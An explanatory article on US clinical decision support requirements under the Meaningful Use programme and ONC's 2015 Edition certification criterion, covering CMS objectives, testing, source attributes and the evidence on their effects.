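# Clinical decision support rules under Meaningful Use and the 2015 Edition, and their replacement by HTI-1

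## The Meaningful Use programme and its decision support objectives

Clinical decision support (CDS) is the part of an electronic health record that gives clinicians, other staff or patients relevant information or advice at a useful moment. Examples include warnings that a newly ordered drug interacts with one the patient already takes, and order sets, which group the usual tests and treatments for a condition so that a doctor can order them together. CDS can also be as subtle as a display that shows abnormal blood pressure readings in red and normal ones in black, an example from ONC's tipsheet *Clinical Decision Support* (2014).

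From 2011 the US government paid hospitals and clinicians to use records with functions like these, under a programme generally known as Meaningful Use. To get the money, a provider had to have some decision support switched on. The government also certified the software, and one certification criterion, at 45 CFR 170.315(a)(9), required it to show users where its advice came from. A federal rule of 2024 replaced that criterion with one that also covers predictive models, and a rule of October 2026 removes most of what the 2024 rule added.

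### Who paid and who certified

Congress created the programme in the HITECH Act, part of the economic stimulus law of 2009. InformationWeek's *Meaningful Use Stage 2 Rules Finalized* put the programme's size at $27 billion. Providers earned bonus payments through Medicare (the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65), Medicaid (the joint federal and state scheme for people on low incomes), or in some cases both. From 2015 Medicare also penalised providers who had not achieved Meaningful Use.

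The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wrote the objectives that providers had to meet and made the Medicare payments, while the states made the Medicaid payments. A CMS (2010) fact sheet called "demonstrating meaningful use" the key to receiving the money, and providers had to do it with certified software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) decided what that software had to do. Its first certification criteria, published in the Federal Register (2010) that January, set the minimum capabilities a record system needed to support the programme's first stage.

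ONC made sure that record systems could deliver decision support, and CMS tried to make sure that providers used it. Neither agency checked the advice that the systems gave. When commenters worried in 2015 that they might have to use only ONC-certified decision support, CMS replied that certification covered the software module and its capabilities. It did not cover the alerts and reference material that a hospital ran through the module, which were up to the hospital.

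### Stage 1: from five rules to one

CMS first proposed that every participating clinician and hospital put five decision support rules in place. A decision support rule automatically displays a certain message when the record shows a certain combination of facts. The HIT Policy Committee, a federal advisory body, had recommended requiring only one.

Hospital informatics chiefs were uneasy about it. In the trade magazine HealthExec's article *Clinical Decision Support*, Robert Murphy of Memorial Hermann in Houston said that his hospitals already ran about 75 rules and that he did not know how many would count. One question was whether a hospital would get credit for a rule about giving aspirin to heart attack patients before admission, when the official quality measure concerned aspirin at discharge. Gerard Burns of MedStar Health in Maryland said, "Rules are expensive and they're tough,"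 and added that doctors hated the ones that added nothing.

CMS's final rule of July 2010, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, reduced the requirement to one decision support rule. CMS accepted that providers would do better to get a single rule right first, and that badly implemented decision support does harm when people attempt too much too soon. It also dropped the proposed links to diagnostic test ordering and quality measures. (The preamble still has a passage requiring "at least one of the five rules" to relate to a quality measure, apparently left over from a draft.) Clinicians now had to implement one rule relevant to their specialty or to a high clinical priority, and hospitals had to implement one related to a high-priority condition.

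Providers showed that they had met the objective through attestation, a formal statement of their own compliance, which in this case was a yes-or-no answer. According to CMS's instruction sheet for clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Rule* (2013), a clinician had to attest "yes" to having had one rule in place for the whole reporting period, which was 90 days in a provider's first year. There were no exclusions. The hospital sheet, also called *Clinical Decision Support Rule* (2013), has the same terms.

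Warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies did not count towards the one required decision support rule. The table of Stage 1 objectives in National Academies Press' *Summary Overview of Meaningful Use Objectives* lists them as a separate objective, which a provider met by keeping the checks enabled for the whole reporting period. If the warnings had counted towards both objectives, the decision support objective would have added almost no new requirements.

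The objective also included "the ability to track compliance with that rule". When commenters asked how this related to the measure, CMS answered that it had left tracking out of the measure. The software had to be able to track compliance, but providers did not have to show CMS or a state how often clinicians followed the advice or what resulted, either when attesting or in a later review. Under CMS policy, a provider who met the measure had met the objective, even where the two differed.

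CMS left the choice of rule to the provider. Nearly half of the commenters who mentioned decision support wanted the term clarified, some because it was too vague and some because it was too specific. CMS declined to narrow it, reasoning that the useful rule depends on a provider's workflow and patients, which the provider knows and CMS does not. That seems right, since the same objective had to fit a paediatrician, a surgeon and a rural hospital. But the final measure did not require the rule to be new or to address anything the provider did badly, so a hospital could meet it with a rule for something it already did well. Ben Kanter of Palomar Pomerado Health, a hospital system near San Diego, had told HealthExec that "you can't game the system" this way. He said it made little sense to write rules for care that was already close to perfect, and thought CMS might refuse credit for them.

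### Stage 2: five interventions and the drug checks

CMS finalised Stage 2 in the Federal Register (2012), and it began in 2014. It returned the number to five, requiring providers to implement five "interventions" related to four or more clinical quality measures. A clinical quality measure is a standard statistic about care, such as how many patients a doctor has screened for tobacco use and helped to quit. CMS deliberately changed the word "rule" to "intervention" to include order sets, documentation templates and reference links as well as automatic messages.

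CMS had proposed tying the five interventions to five measures. Several commenters wanted at least one intervention to address efficiency, such as an alert when a doctor orders a test that the patient has just had. CMS lowered the number of measures to four to allow for this, but it did not require the efficiency intervention, only suggested it. Providers without four relevant measures could choose interventions for their patients' high-priority conditions.

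The drug-drug and drug-allergy checks moved into the same objective as a second measure, still separate from the five interventions. CMS excluded clinicians who wrote fewer than 100 medication orders in the reporting period from this measure, the only exclusion in the objective's history. It later refused to scale that threshold to the length of the period, so a clinician reporting on 90 days could claim the exclusion more easily than one reporting on a full year.

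Much of the rest loosened terms that commenters had found too strict. An intervention had to appear at a relevant point in care, either before a clinician acted or as they acted. A provider could swap interventions during the year if five were always running. CMS let the interventions relate to any quality measure in the programme, including ones a provider never reported, because providers often did not know until the end of the period which measures they would report.

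Several commenters raised alert fatigue. CMS's tipsheet *Clinical Decision Support* (2014) defines this as a provider getting so many alerts, some of them irrelevant, that they begin to override or ignore further ones. They can then miss an important warning. The commenters cited studies suggesting that clinicians disable or ignore repeated alerts, with adverse effects on safety. CMS conceded that this could happen but kept the objective, and told providers to weigh the risk themselves and consider interventions that do not interrupt. Its example was a visit form for diabetic patients with a required section for the foot exam, which other patients' forms leave out.

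This answer fits the five interventions fairly well, since a provider could meet that measure without a single pop-up, but it fits the drug checks badly. Those checks are interruptive almost by nature, they can fire on any prescription, and every hospital and nearly every prescribing clinician had to keep them on. If the objective contributed to alert fatigue, the drug-check measure is more likely to be the cause. CMS let providers decide how to set up the checks, though, and certified software had to let them adjust the severity level of drug-drug warnings.

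The requirement of five was probably not demanding for many hospitals. Commenters cited an American Hospital Association survey in which 73 percent of hospitals could already do the drug checks and at least one other decision support function in autumn 2011. Some commenters said providers could easily manage twice the proposed number. But specialists complained that few of the quality measures were relevant to their patients.

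Audits required little more than attestation did. According to CMS, an intervention did not have to be triggered during the reporting period. A practice with a tool for choosing tuberculosis antibiotics got credit for it even if no tuberculosis patient came in. Screenshots of the tool, with a description of when it would appear, were acceptable evidence.

### The 2015 changes and Stage 3

By October 2015 the programme was behind schedule. More than 60 percent of hospitals and about 90 percent of physicians had yet to attest to Stage 2, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS releases final rule for EHR reporting period in 2015*. CMS responded by putting all participants on a single set of objectives for 2015 to 2017, which kept largely the Stage 2 objectives and cut many of the others. It published them with the Stage 3 rules in the Federal Register (2015).

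The decision support objective was unchanged, with the same five interventions, four quality measures, drug checks, and exclusion for clinicians who wrote few medication orders. For 2015 only, CMS added a transition option that let providers that had expected to be in Stage 1 that year implement one rule instead of the five interventions. The option replaced only the first measure, so these providers still had to run the drug checks, according to CMS's hospital instruction sheet, *Clinical Decision Support* (2015).

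CMS rejected most requests for more relief. Some commenters wanted three interventions instead of five, or an exclusion for highly specialised clinicians. One feared that large organisations with highly specialised clinicians would have to build tools useful to only a few of them. CMS replied that, given the many kinds of decision support available, it did not believe any provider would be unable to find five. It also refused to let a group practice attest on behalf of its members, saying that each clinician should choose interventions to improve care and not "to avoid a potential audit failure".

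For Stage 3, CMS reworded the objective slightly and kept both measures unchanged. It clarified that "enabled" meant actively using the drug checks, not just having them available. Stage 3 was to be optional in 2017 and compulsory from 2018.

### How the objective ended

The Stage 3 version of the objective never took effect for most providers. CMS dropped the decision support and computerised order entry objectives for hospitals, starting in 2017, as part of changes meant to reduce the reporting burden. It made the change in the 2017 hospital outpatient payment rule, announced on 1 November 2016 (CMS press release, 2016). CMS's *Overview of the OPPS/ASC Final Rule Changes for the EHR Incentive Programs* (2016) limits the change to hospitals that attested to CMS, including those that drew on both Medicare and Medicaid.

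The decision support objective also ended for Medicare clinicians in 2017, when they began reporting under the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which adjusts Medicare fees according to a score. CMS did not carry the objective over into the health records part of that score. The objective lasted longest in Medicaid, where clinicians who attested to their states continued to meet the Stage 3 version until the Medicaid incentive payments ended in 2021.

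CMS's stated reason for dropping the hospital objective was that the measures had "topped out", according to *Meaningful Use Changes in 2017 OPPS Final Rule* (2016), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. This meant that performance was so high that the measures no longer distinguished between providers. CMS had rejected the same argument a year earlier, when one commenter called the drug checks topped out and others said the same of order entry. The agency kept the drug checks because of their importance for safety, and said of order entry that high performance was "not the only consideration".

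It is odd to call the decision support measure topped out, because its design ensured near-perfect performance among successful participants from the start. Hospitals answered yes or no, and any hospital that answered no failed the objective and therefore the programme. Order entry was measured as a percentage, so a hospital could score 65 or 95.

### What studies found about decision support

In 2010 CMS justified the objective by stating that "significant evidence exists" for a substantial positive effect of decision support on quality, safety and efficiency. It used nearly the same words in 2015 and cited no studies in either passage. Research partly supports the claim.

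The best evidence on decision support comes from controlled trials. Janice Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 of them, covering about 1.2 million patients, in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (2020). Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care, such as a vaccine or a test, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In the most successful quarter of trials, the gain ranged from 10 to 62 points. In the 30 trials that also reported whether patients reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 points. A typical system therefore changes what clinicians do modestly, and its effect on patients' health is hard to detect. A few systems do very well, for reasons the trials do not fully explain.

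Outside trials, the results were worse, at least before the programme began. In *Electronic Health Records and Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2011), Max Romano and Randall Stafford used national survey data on 255,402 outpatient visits from 2005 to 2007 to compare care on 20 quality indicators. Among visits where the doctor used an electronic record, those with decision support did significantly better on only one indicator. This is weak evidence against good decision support, because the comparison was cross-sectional and the survey recorded only whether a practice had decision support, not what it advised or whether anyone looked at it. But the presence of the function is close to what CMS later paid for.

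Spencer Jones and colleagues reviewed the literature with the federal programme in mind in *Health Information Technology* (2014). Of the 236 studies they found, 57 percent dealt with decision support or order entry. Of all 236, 56 percent reported uniformly positive results and another 21 percent reported mixed but mostly positive ones. Publication bias can inflate these shares of positive studies, and they don't measure how large the effects were. The reviewers' main complaint was that most studies described the setting and the implementation too thinly for a reader to tell why one system worked and another failed. A commenter on the Stage 3 rule similarly asked the government for research into which interventions are most valuable and where in the workflow to put them. CMS said that it and ONC would consider further guidance.

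### What studies found about the federal programme

There is less evidence on Meaningful Use itself, and none of these studies separates the effect of the decision support objective from that of the dozen or more other objectives that providers met at the same time.

*Meaningful Use and Quality of Care* (Lipika Samal and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct comparison, though a small one. It covered 858 physicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and its affiliated practices, 540 of whom had achieved Meaningful Use. On seven measures of care for chronic disease, those 540 did marginally better than the others on two and worse on two, with no difference on three. All the physicians worked in one organisation that had been building decision support for decades, so those who did not qualify probably had much the same tools. A null result was therefore likely even if the programme improved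 care elsewhere.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems in US Hospitals From 2009 to 2018* (2020), by David Classen and colleagues, reports the results of a test in which hospitals entered orders, some of them dangerous, for simulated patients and recorded whether the system warned them. Across 2,314 hospitals, the average score rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018. Scores on basic checks, which include drug allergies and drug-drug interactions, rose from 69.8 to 85.6 percent. Scores on more advanced checks, such as whether the dose suits the patient's kidney function, rose from 29.6 to 46.1 percent.

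The timing fits the programme, and the basic checks the government required ended the decade at the higher level. But there is no comparison group, and hospitals were buying better systems for many reasons in those years. By 2018, nearly every US hospital had certified software and had been attesting for years that its drug checks were on, yet the systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in that year's test.

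### What a "yes" could show

A hospital that answered yes was confirming that certain functions were on. Under the objective, CMS did not collect the data it would have needed to learn whether care had improved, such as how often the advice appeared, whether clinicians followed it, and how their patients fared against similar patients without it. In Stage 2, it stated that providers did not have to demonstrate better performance on the quality measures. CMS could not easily work out the effect on care from other data either. Providers reported quality measures to CMS, but the interventions could relate to measures they did not report, so a hospital's published results might be unrelated to its decision support.

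CMS required more for order entry than for decision support. It set percentage thresholds for order entry partly because it worried that a provider might set up a test environment, enter a single order and never roll the function out. The same concern applies to decision support, since a provider could turn on a tool that nobody ever sees.

The weaker test can still be defended. Decision support is mostly harder to count than orders. One commenter told CMS in 2015 that tracking compliance favours pop-ups, because the software can log a pop-up and the doctor's response to it, while nobody can readily log the effect of a well-designed order set. Paying by the number of alerts shown or accepted would therefore have pushed hospitals towards pop-ups, the kind of decision support most likely to cause alert fatigue. In 2010 many practices were also installing their first electronic record. Requiring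 one rule, chosen by the people who would have to work with it, was a simple way to make these practices set up decision support and learn how bad alerts disrupt their work.

That argument is reasonable for 2011 but gets weaker every year after. CMS had presented the single rule as a foundation for "much more expansive" decision support in the near future. By Stage 3 the requirement had grown from one intervention to five, but providers still demonstrated compliance just by answering "yes".

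## What certified software had to do under § 170.315(a)(9)

Providers who answered "yes" had to use certified software that met ONC's criterion for decision support. ONC wrote a version of the criterion for each of the 2011, 2014 and 2015 Editions of its certification rules. The 2015 version, § 170.315(a)(9), was part of the Base EHR definition, the minimum set of capabilities a provider's record system needed for the provider to take part in the federal programmes.

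### The 2011 and 2014 versions

The 2011 Edition used the same wording in its separate criteria for clinics, § 170.304(e), and hospitals, § 170.306(c), as the hospital text in Vistapedia's *MU Stage1 Final Rule* shows. In addition to drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks, software had to run automated rules based on the problem list (the patient's diagnoses), the medication list, demographics and laboratory results. It also had to produce "notifications and care suggestions" in real time.

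The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the tests for this edition, and its *Test Procedure for §170.304 (e) Clinical Decision Support* (2010) quotes ONC's explanation of the terms. "Real-time" meant at the point of clinical decision making, while the clinician was using the record, so a report that ran overnight and reached the doctor in the morning did not qualify. A notification did not have to be a pop-up or a sound. ONC agreed with commenters that there might be better ways to get a clinician's attention and left the design to developers. CMS expected the software to be able to track compliance with a rule, but the criterion had no paragraph on tracking and NIST did not test for it.

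The 2014 Edition put clinics and hospitals under one criterion, § 170.314(a)(8), and added requirements. The OpenEMR Project Wiki's *Clinical decision support (MU2)* page adds medication allergies and vital signs to the four kinds of data. Developers could pass the 2011 test with a single rule, but they now had to show interventions for each of the six kinds of data and for at least one combination of them. Only "a limited set of identified users" could turn the interventions on. ONC also added links to reference material, settings that varied with the user's role, the use of data received from other providers, and the source attributes.

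### The 2015 text, paragraph by paragraph

ONC published the 2015 criterion that October (Federal Register, 2015). It kept most of the 2014 version but removed the words "automatically" and "trigger", which had confused people about what counted as an intervention. ONC meant to include dashboards that are already on the screen and reference links that do nothing until the user clicks them.

Under **paragraph (i)**, interventions must occur while a user is interacting with the software. This restates the old real-time requirement. The user need not be a clinician. ONC's companion guide for developers, *Clinical decision support (CDS)* (2015), gives a clerical worker and a patient as examples.

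**Paragraph (ii)** requires that a limited set of identified users, such as system administrators, be able to configure the interventions and reference links by user role, so that a pharmacist and a receptionist can get different messages from the same record. It also lists the six kinds of data: problems, medications, medication allergies, at least one demographic (such as sex or date of birth), laboratory tests and vital signs. A later version of the text, which FindLaw reproduces, replaces medication allergies with a broader "allergy and intolerance list".

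The software must also be able to use the medications, allergies and problems that a clinic takes in from another provider's referral summary. According to the companion guide, it only has to behave differently after the data arrive than it did before. It does not have to show anything at the moment they arrive.

**Paragraph (iii)** covers evidence-based decision support interventions, meaning advice triggered by patient data under rules drawn from research or a guideline. The limited set of users must be able to activate interventions based on each of the six kinds of data and on at least one combination of them. The drug checks do not count towards this requirement, just as they did not count towards CMS's requirements for one rule or five interventions.

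**Paragraph (iv)** covers linked referential CDS, a link from the patient's record to reference material that fits the patient's data. The software has to use Infobutton, a standard from the health data standards body HL7 that sets the format for a record system's requests to an online source. For example, when a clinician clicks on a diagnosis in the problem list, the software sends the source a request containing the diagnosis and perhaps the patient's age, and the source returns matching material. ONC accepted two versions of the standard, one of which sends the request as a web address containing these details.

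The 2014 Edition had let developers use either Infobutton or another method. Several commenters wanted to keep more options in the 2015 Edition. ONC replied that a product could still offer other methods, and that developers would save effort because they no longer needed to get those methods tested.

As written, the 2014 criterion required reference links based on each of the six kinds of data. In December 2012, ONC announced that it would not require separate tests for vital signs or medication allergies because the Infobutton guides did not support them, according to a draft of ONC's *Test Procedure for §170.314(a)(8) Clinical Decision Support*. ONC also required no separate test for demographics such as age, which it treated as a way to refine a request.

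The 2015 text requires links based only on problems, medications and demographics, not laboratory results. In its March proposed rule (Federal Register, 2015), ONC discussed the same limitation in a related criterion on educational material for patients. It wrote that Infobutton could probably find something useful for a result like "E. coli", but not necessarily for a numerical result.

The criterion did not require anyone to check the linked reference material. Multiple commenters wanted it vetted for accuracy and reading level, but ONC answered that this was beyond the scope of its proposal. ONC does not certify publishers of reference material, and a developer could demonstrate the function with any source that supported Infobutton.

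The last paragraph, (v), lists the source attributes, the facts about the origin of the advice that a user must be able to review.

### An illustrative example: the overdue HbA1c test

Suppose a clinic wants a reminder to appear when a patient with diabetes has gone more than six months without an HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months.

The reminder appears when the patient's problem list includes diabetes and the laboratory results show no HbA1c test from the past six months. Under paragraph (iii), this is an intervention based on a combination of data.

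A system administrator, one of the few people with permission, switches the rule on and sets it to appear for doctors and nurses but not reception staff.

In March a doctor opens the record of a patient whose last result dates from the previous July. The software checks the two conditions and displays a reminder such as "HbA1c overdue: last result 8 months ago". The criterion does not specify the form of the reminder, so it could be a pop-up, an entry in a side panel or an unfinished item on the visit form. Nor does the criterion require a button for ordering the test, though one would be useful. The doctor can look up where the reminder came from, and can click on "diabetes" in the problem list to get reference material through Infobutton.

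Suppose the patient in this example is new and has come with an electronic referral summary from another clinic. Once the receiving clinic has added the diagnosis to its own record, certified software must be able to use it to trigger the reminder. But the criterion does not require the same for laboratory results in the summary. ONC dropped that requirement in the final rule after a commenter pointed out that a companion criterion on reconciling incoming data did not cover laboratory results. If the other clinic did an HbA1c test three weeks ago, a certified product could still show the test as overdue, and reminders like that add to alert fatigue.

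### How a product passed

For the 2011 Edition, testing bodies authorised by ONC used a NIST procedure that left almost every choice to the developer. The developer picked the rule, supplied the patient record, listed the steps that would trigger the rule, and described the notification that would appear. The tester confirmed that the product contained the rule, that the rule used the right kinds of data, and that it had logic for when to start and what to do. The tester then followed the developer's steps and checked that the notification appeared as described. NIST stated that the procedure did not fully evaluate whether the rules were valid.

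The draft procedure for the 2014 Edition tests permissions more thoroughly. A user with the right access switches on the interventions, and a second user tries to do the same and fails. Another user opens a patient's record and sees each intervention with its source. Then someone whose role excludes the interventions opens the same record and sees none of them. The developer also has to show a log of when interventions were active. These steps do test whether the software hides advice from the wrong people, but the draft has no step for judging the advice itself.

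Testing became lighter for the 2015 Edition. ONC's test procedure, also called *Clinical decision support (CDS)* (2016), at first required a laboratory to verify each function. From 21 September 2017, the developer only had to submit a declaration that its product met the criterion, and the tester checked that the document contained all the required items. Developers still had to meet a separate, more demanding criterion, "safety-enhanced design", by showing that they had designed decision support around its users and tried it out with them.

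Passing this criterion therefore showed that the product could run an intervention or, after 2017, that its developer said it could. It did not show that the advice was sound. An HbA1c rule with an interval of six years instead of six months would also have met paragraph (iii). Nor did it show how the software would behave once a hospital had installed it and changed the settings. ONC accepted this limit, writing in the Federal Register that certification focuses on what software can demonstrate "and not on how it is subsequently used".

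There is a good case for certifying software without judging the clinical merit of its rules. Hospitals write or buy their own rules after installation, so evaluating the developer's demonstration rule would have revealed little about the advice doctors later saw. ONC would also have had to take positions on clinical questions and revise them whenever the evidence changed.

But testers could have brought their own simulated patients, as in the hospital safety test that Classen and colleagues reported on. That would have been a stronger check, and it would not have required judging every rule. A developer that picks its own patient and rule is unlikely to expose the kinds of failures found that way.

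### What ONC proposed for 2015 and left out

In March 2015 ONC proposed that software record how users responded to each intervention. The software would have had to log at least one action, such as accepting, declining, ignoring or overriding the advice, along with who took it, and produce a readable display or report of these actions. The idea originally covered only the drug checks, but ONC extended it to all interventions at commenters' suggestion. ONC thought the records could help hospitals improve their interventions and make care safer. It did not want developers to meet the requirement by interrupting doctors to ask for reasons.

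The final rule dropped the proposal. Many commenters had said that existing systems already let providers document their decisions about interventions, and that providers did not need the function to meet CMS's objectives. ONC agreed and added that developers could now put more effort into other requirements, including data exchange between systems.

The claim that systems already had the function is a weak reason to leave out the requirement. If it was true, the requirement would have added little work for developers beyond testing. The claim also does not fully address the proposal, because a place to document a decision does not show a hospital how often its doctors dismiss the HbA1c reminder, as a report would. The point about CMS's objectives was correct, but only because CMS had chosen not to ask for such data. ONC returned to user feedback in HTI-1.

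ONC also asked whether software should be able to request reference material in the patient's preferred language. Supporters said this would reduce health disparities. Opponents said that sources rarely offer material in more than the three or four most common languages. ONC did not include the requirement, judging that it would achieve less than others, such as recording the patient's language in a structured form.

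ONC proposed two new criteria for sharing decision support between systems, based on standards from Health eDecisions, a project it sponsored. The first, § 170.315(a)(22), would have certified software's ability to send and receive rules, order sets and documentation templates as machine-readable files. The second, (a)(23), would have certified a record system's ability to send a patient's data to an outside service and get guidance back, such as a drug dose or a schedule of vaccines due. ONC expected standard formats to shorten the time before new evidence and guidelines reached clinical practice.

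ONC had already proposed both criteria in 2014 and put them off. Commenters had wanted more clarity about the file format, and that year's final rule made only a few changes. The 2015 Edition included neither criterion. According to the March proposal, Health eDecisions had finished and a successor project was working on a common language for decision support and quality measures, so a criterion tied to the older format might soon have been out of date. Without such a criterion, though, a clinic that had written a good HbA1c reminder had no certified way to pass it to a clinic with a different record system.

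## The source attributes: citation, developer, funding and dates

For evidence-based interventions, paragraph (v) required certified software to let a user look up four source attributes: the research or guideline behind the advice, the developer who turned it into a working rule, the funding source for that work, and the release and revision dates.

ONC introduced the requirement in the 2014 Edition and carried it into the 2015 Edition without changing what developers had to do. The decision support section of ONC's 2015 final rule mentions no comments about the attributes, so the public argument over them dates almost entirely from 2012.

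### Where the requirement came from

In its letter of advice on Stage 2, the HIT Policy Committee (2011) listed five features that decision support should have for certification. The first was "Display source/citation of CDS", and the list did not mention developers, funding or dates. The HIT Standards Committee, which advised ONC on certification criteria, recommended that software display the source attributes or make them available. ONC expanded this into the four attributes it eventually required, which were citation, developer, funding and dates.

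ONC's stated reason was that the information would let users "fully evaluate the intervention". CMS was more specific in its Stage 2 proposal: it wanted providers to be able to tell whether the evidence was current and whether an intervention's sponsor had "conflicting business interests". Its examples of such sponsors were drug companies, device manufacturers and pharmacy benefits managers, which run prescription drug plans. *More on Clinical Decison Support and EMRs*, a March 2012 HealthWorks Collective article by William Hyman, a retired professor of biomedical engineering, quotes the CMS passage.

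Many commenters supported the proposal, according to ONC's final rule in the Federal Register that September. Some worried that displaying the attributes would distract users, and ONC answered that software did not have to show them automatically. Others pointed out that hospitals write some rules themselves without basing them on a publication, and that the developer and funding source might be hard to identify. ONC kept both attributes but let software show that the funding source was unknown.

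One commenter wanted a fifth attribute, the clinical quality measures related to an intervention. ONC declined because many interventions had no direct link to a measure. That is true, but most providers still had to identify such links to meet CMS's Stage 2 objective, and a field in the software would have been a natural place to record them.

### The four attributes

ONC defined the bibliographic citation as a reference to published clinical research that documents the value of the intervention. The regulation also accepts a guideline. A clinician can use the citation to check whether the advice matches its source and whether the patients studied resemble the current patient. The citation also helps the clinician distinguish advice based on a large trial from advice based on local habit. If no publication existed, the software had to make that clear. ONC considered this useful too, since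 a doctor who learns that there is no published evidence may decide to ignore the advice or follow it anyway.

The developer is whoever translated the research or guideline into a form a computer can run, not whoever wrote the guideline. This could be a company that sells medical content, the maker of the record system, or a hospital employee. ONC pointed out that this translation always involves interpretation. For example, someone has to decide which diagnosis codes count as diabetes, so two developers using the same guideline could produce reminders that appear for different patients. If the developer is identified, clinicians know where to report a mistake, and a hospital that finds one bad rule can more easily look for others from the same source. Otherwise, a clinician may blame the guideline for an error introduced later.

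The funding source is whoever paid for the developer's work. Often this is the developer itself, but it could be a government agency, an insurer, an employer or a company with a product to sell. ONC's example was a state health department that pays a company to turn a guideline into an intervention. Knowing the funding source helps the clinician spot a conflict of interest. If a drug maker paid for a reminder to consider starting a certain class of drug, a doctor would probably want to read the evidence before acting on the reminder.

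The funding attribute covers only who funded the rule's "technical implementation", not who funded the research or the guideline behind it. Suppose a drug company pays for a trial, a guideline panel relies on the trial, and a hospital builds the rule at its own expense. The software would correctly list the hospital as the funding source. A doctor would have to follow the citation and read the disclosures to learn of the drug company's funding.

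The last attribute is the release date and any revision dates "of the intervention or reference source". A doctor can use them to spot a rule that nobody has updated since its guideline changed. The wording doesn't specify whether a developer should date the rule or its source material, and those dates can be years apart. A recent revision date also doesn't guarantee a recent clinical review, because a programmer may have changed a diagnosis code without anyone reviewing the clinical content.

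### The attributes of the HbA1c reminder

For the overdue HbA1c reminder, the entries would depend on who made it. The ones below are invented.

| Attribute | If the clinic wrote the rule | If the clinic bought the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic citation | National diabetes guideline, 2015, chapter on monitoring | National diabetes guideline, 2015, chapter on monitoring |
| Developer | The clinic's quality team | A company that sells decision support rules |
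| Funding source | The clinic | Unknown |
| Release and revision dates | Released May 2016, revised January 2017 | Released September 2015, no revisions |

Both columns would have been acceptable under ONC's guidance, including the "unknown".

Suppose the guideline recommends a test every six months for patients whose blood sugar is stable and every three months for those who have just changed treatment, but the rule uses six months for everyone. A doctor who checked the cited guideline could see that the reminder comes too late for a patient who started insulin in the spring, and would know whether to raise this with the quality team or the vendor. But the doctor would have to read the guideline to find the problem, because all four attributes would be accurate.

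### Drug checks and reference links

Several commenters wanted ONC to drop the attributes for drug-drug and drug-allergy warnings. ONC refused because most makers of record systems get the clinical knowledge in their decision support from outside sources, and it wanted clinicians to be able to see those sources. It agreed, however, that some warnings need less explanation. A doctor may not need to scrutinise an allergy warning as closely as a suggestion to prescribe a new drug.

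For these warnings and for linked referential CDS, the software therefore had to identify only the developer and, "where clinically indicated", the bibliographic citation, not the funding source or dates. ONC also accepted "global citations", so if all of a product's drug warnings came from one company's database, a single statement naming the database and the company was enough.

This makes sense for allergies but less sense for drug interactions. One commenter on the same rule complained that interaction databases often produce alerts even when a clinically significant interaction is unlikely. A doctor who doubts such an alert wants the evidence on those two drugs, but a global citation gives only the product's name. The required attributes also did not show whether the hospital was running an old version of the database.

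ONC's explanation covered drug warnings but gave no separate reason for including reference links. Users can often find an article's author and date in the article itself, which may be why ONC asked for less. They are less likely to find out who paid for it, and CMS's concern about sponsors applies as much to an article on treating diabetes as to a reminder. ONC's companion guide, *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, repeats the phrase "where clinically indicated" without explaining it, so developers had to decide when a citation was needed.

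### What "enable a user to review" required

ONC required only that the source attributes be available to the user. An alert could show none of them, as long as the user could "drill down" to another screen or "link out" to a page outside the record to see them.

The regulation did not mention either method. ONC described both in the 2012 preamble and again in the companion guide. In a presentation on the HTI-1 proposal, *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), ONC called this a "historic expectation" that it now wanted to make an explicit requirement.

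ONC was probably right not to require automatic display of the source attributes. Four more lines on every pop-up would have given doctors more to read in alerts they already tend to skip. The drawback is that a doctor has to suspect a problem before looking at them. The attributes are likely to be more useful to the pharmacists and other staff who choose which rules to switch on, because they have more time and can check a source once for everybody.

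Developers of record systems did not have to write the attributes themselves. ONC expected developers that used another company's content to get the information from that company, but the criterion applied only to record systems, not to their suppliers. If a supplier did not disclose its funding, the record system could show the source as unknown. The companion guide does not ask developers to try to find out first. This weakens a rule meant to expose conflicts of interest, because a sponsor with something to hide is the most likely to be listed as unknown.

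ONC also allowed hospitals to use rules written by their own staff. For these rules, the developer was the staff member or department, the funding source was usually the hospital, and there might be no citation. The software had to be able to display this information, but the criterion did not require the hospital to enter it, and empty fields did not affect the vendor's certificate.

Testers at first checked the display of attributes in some detail. ONC's draft test procedure for the 2014 Edition has separate steps for reviewing the attributes of reference links and of drug warnings. These checks ended in 2017 because ONC switched to self-declaration by developers.

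### Whether clinicians saw them

There is little evidence on whether clinicians read the source attributes, and it concerns only whether they had access to them. ONC wrote in its HTI-1 proposal in the Federal Register (2023) that the attributes were "not routinely available to users at the point of care". It had first required certified software to provide them more than a decade earlier. ONC based this statement about availability on conversations with interested parties, and gave no figures on how many hospitals were affected or how often anyone opened the information where it was available.

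ONC did not explain how this could happen in certified products. Some products may have kept the attributes on screens that only administrators used, and some hospitals may never have filled them in. Many clinicians probably didn't know the information was supposed to exist. As late as December 2024, ONC was encouraging them in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

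The attributes may still have been useful. A hospital committee could have used them to reject a badly sourced rule without the doctors ever knowing, but there is no sign that ONC collected information on whether any did, either.

### What the attributes left out

Hyman wrote in 2012, before ONC had settled the list, that disclosure was good but did not account for "the degree of validation of the actual results". He said decision support can look authoritative and still be wrong because the evidence is weak, the software is defective, or the patient falls outside the group for whom the advice is reasonably correct.

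A citation helps reveal weak evidence if someone reads the publication, but none of the attributes helps much in detecting defective software. If the HbA1c reminder failed to recognise results from one of the clinic's laboratories, it would tell doctors to repeat tests that patients had just had, yet its citation, developer, funding source and dates could all be correct. To discover the fault, the clinic would need to know how often the reminder was wrong. In 2015, ONC proposed and then dropped the logging of users' responses. Those logs could have given the clinic a clue, because they would have shown doctors repeatedly dismissing the reminder.

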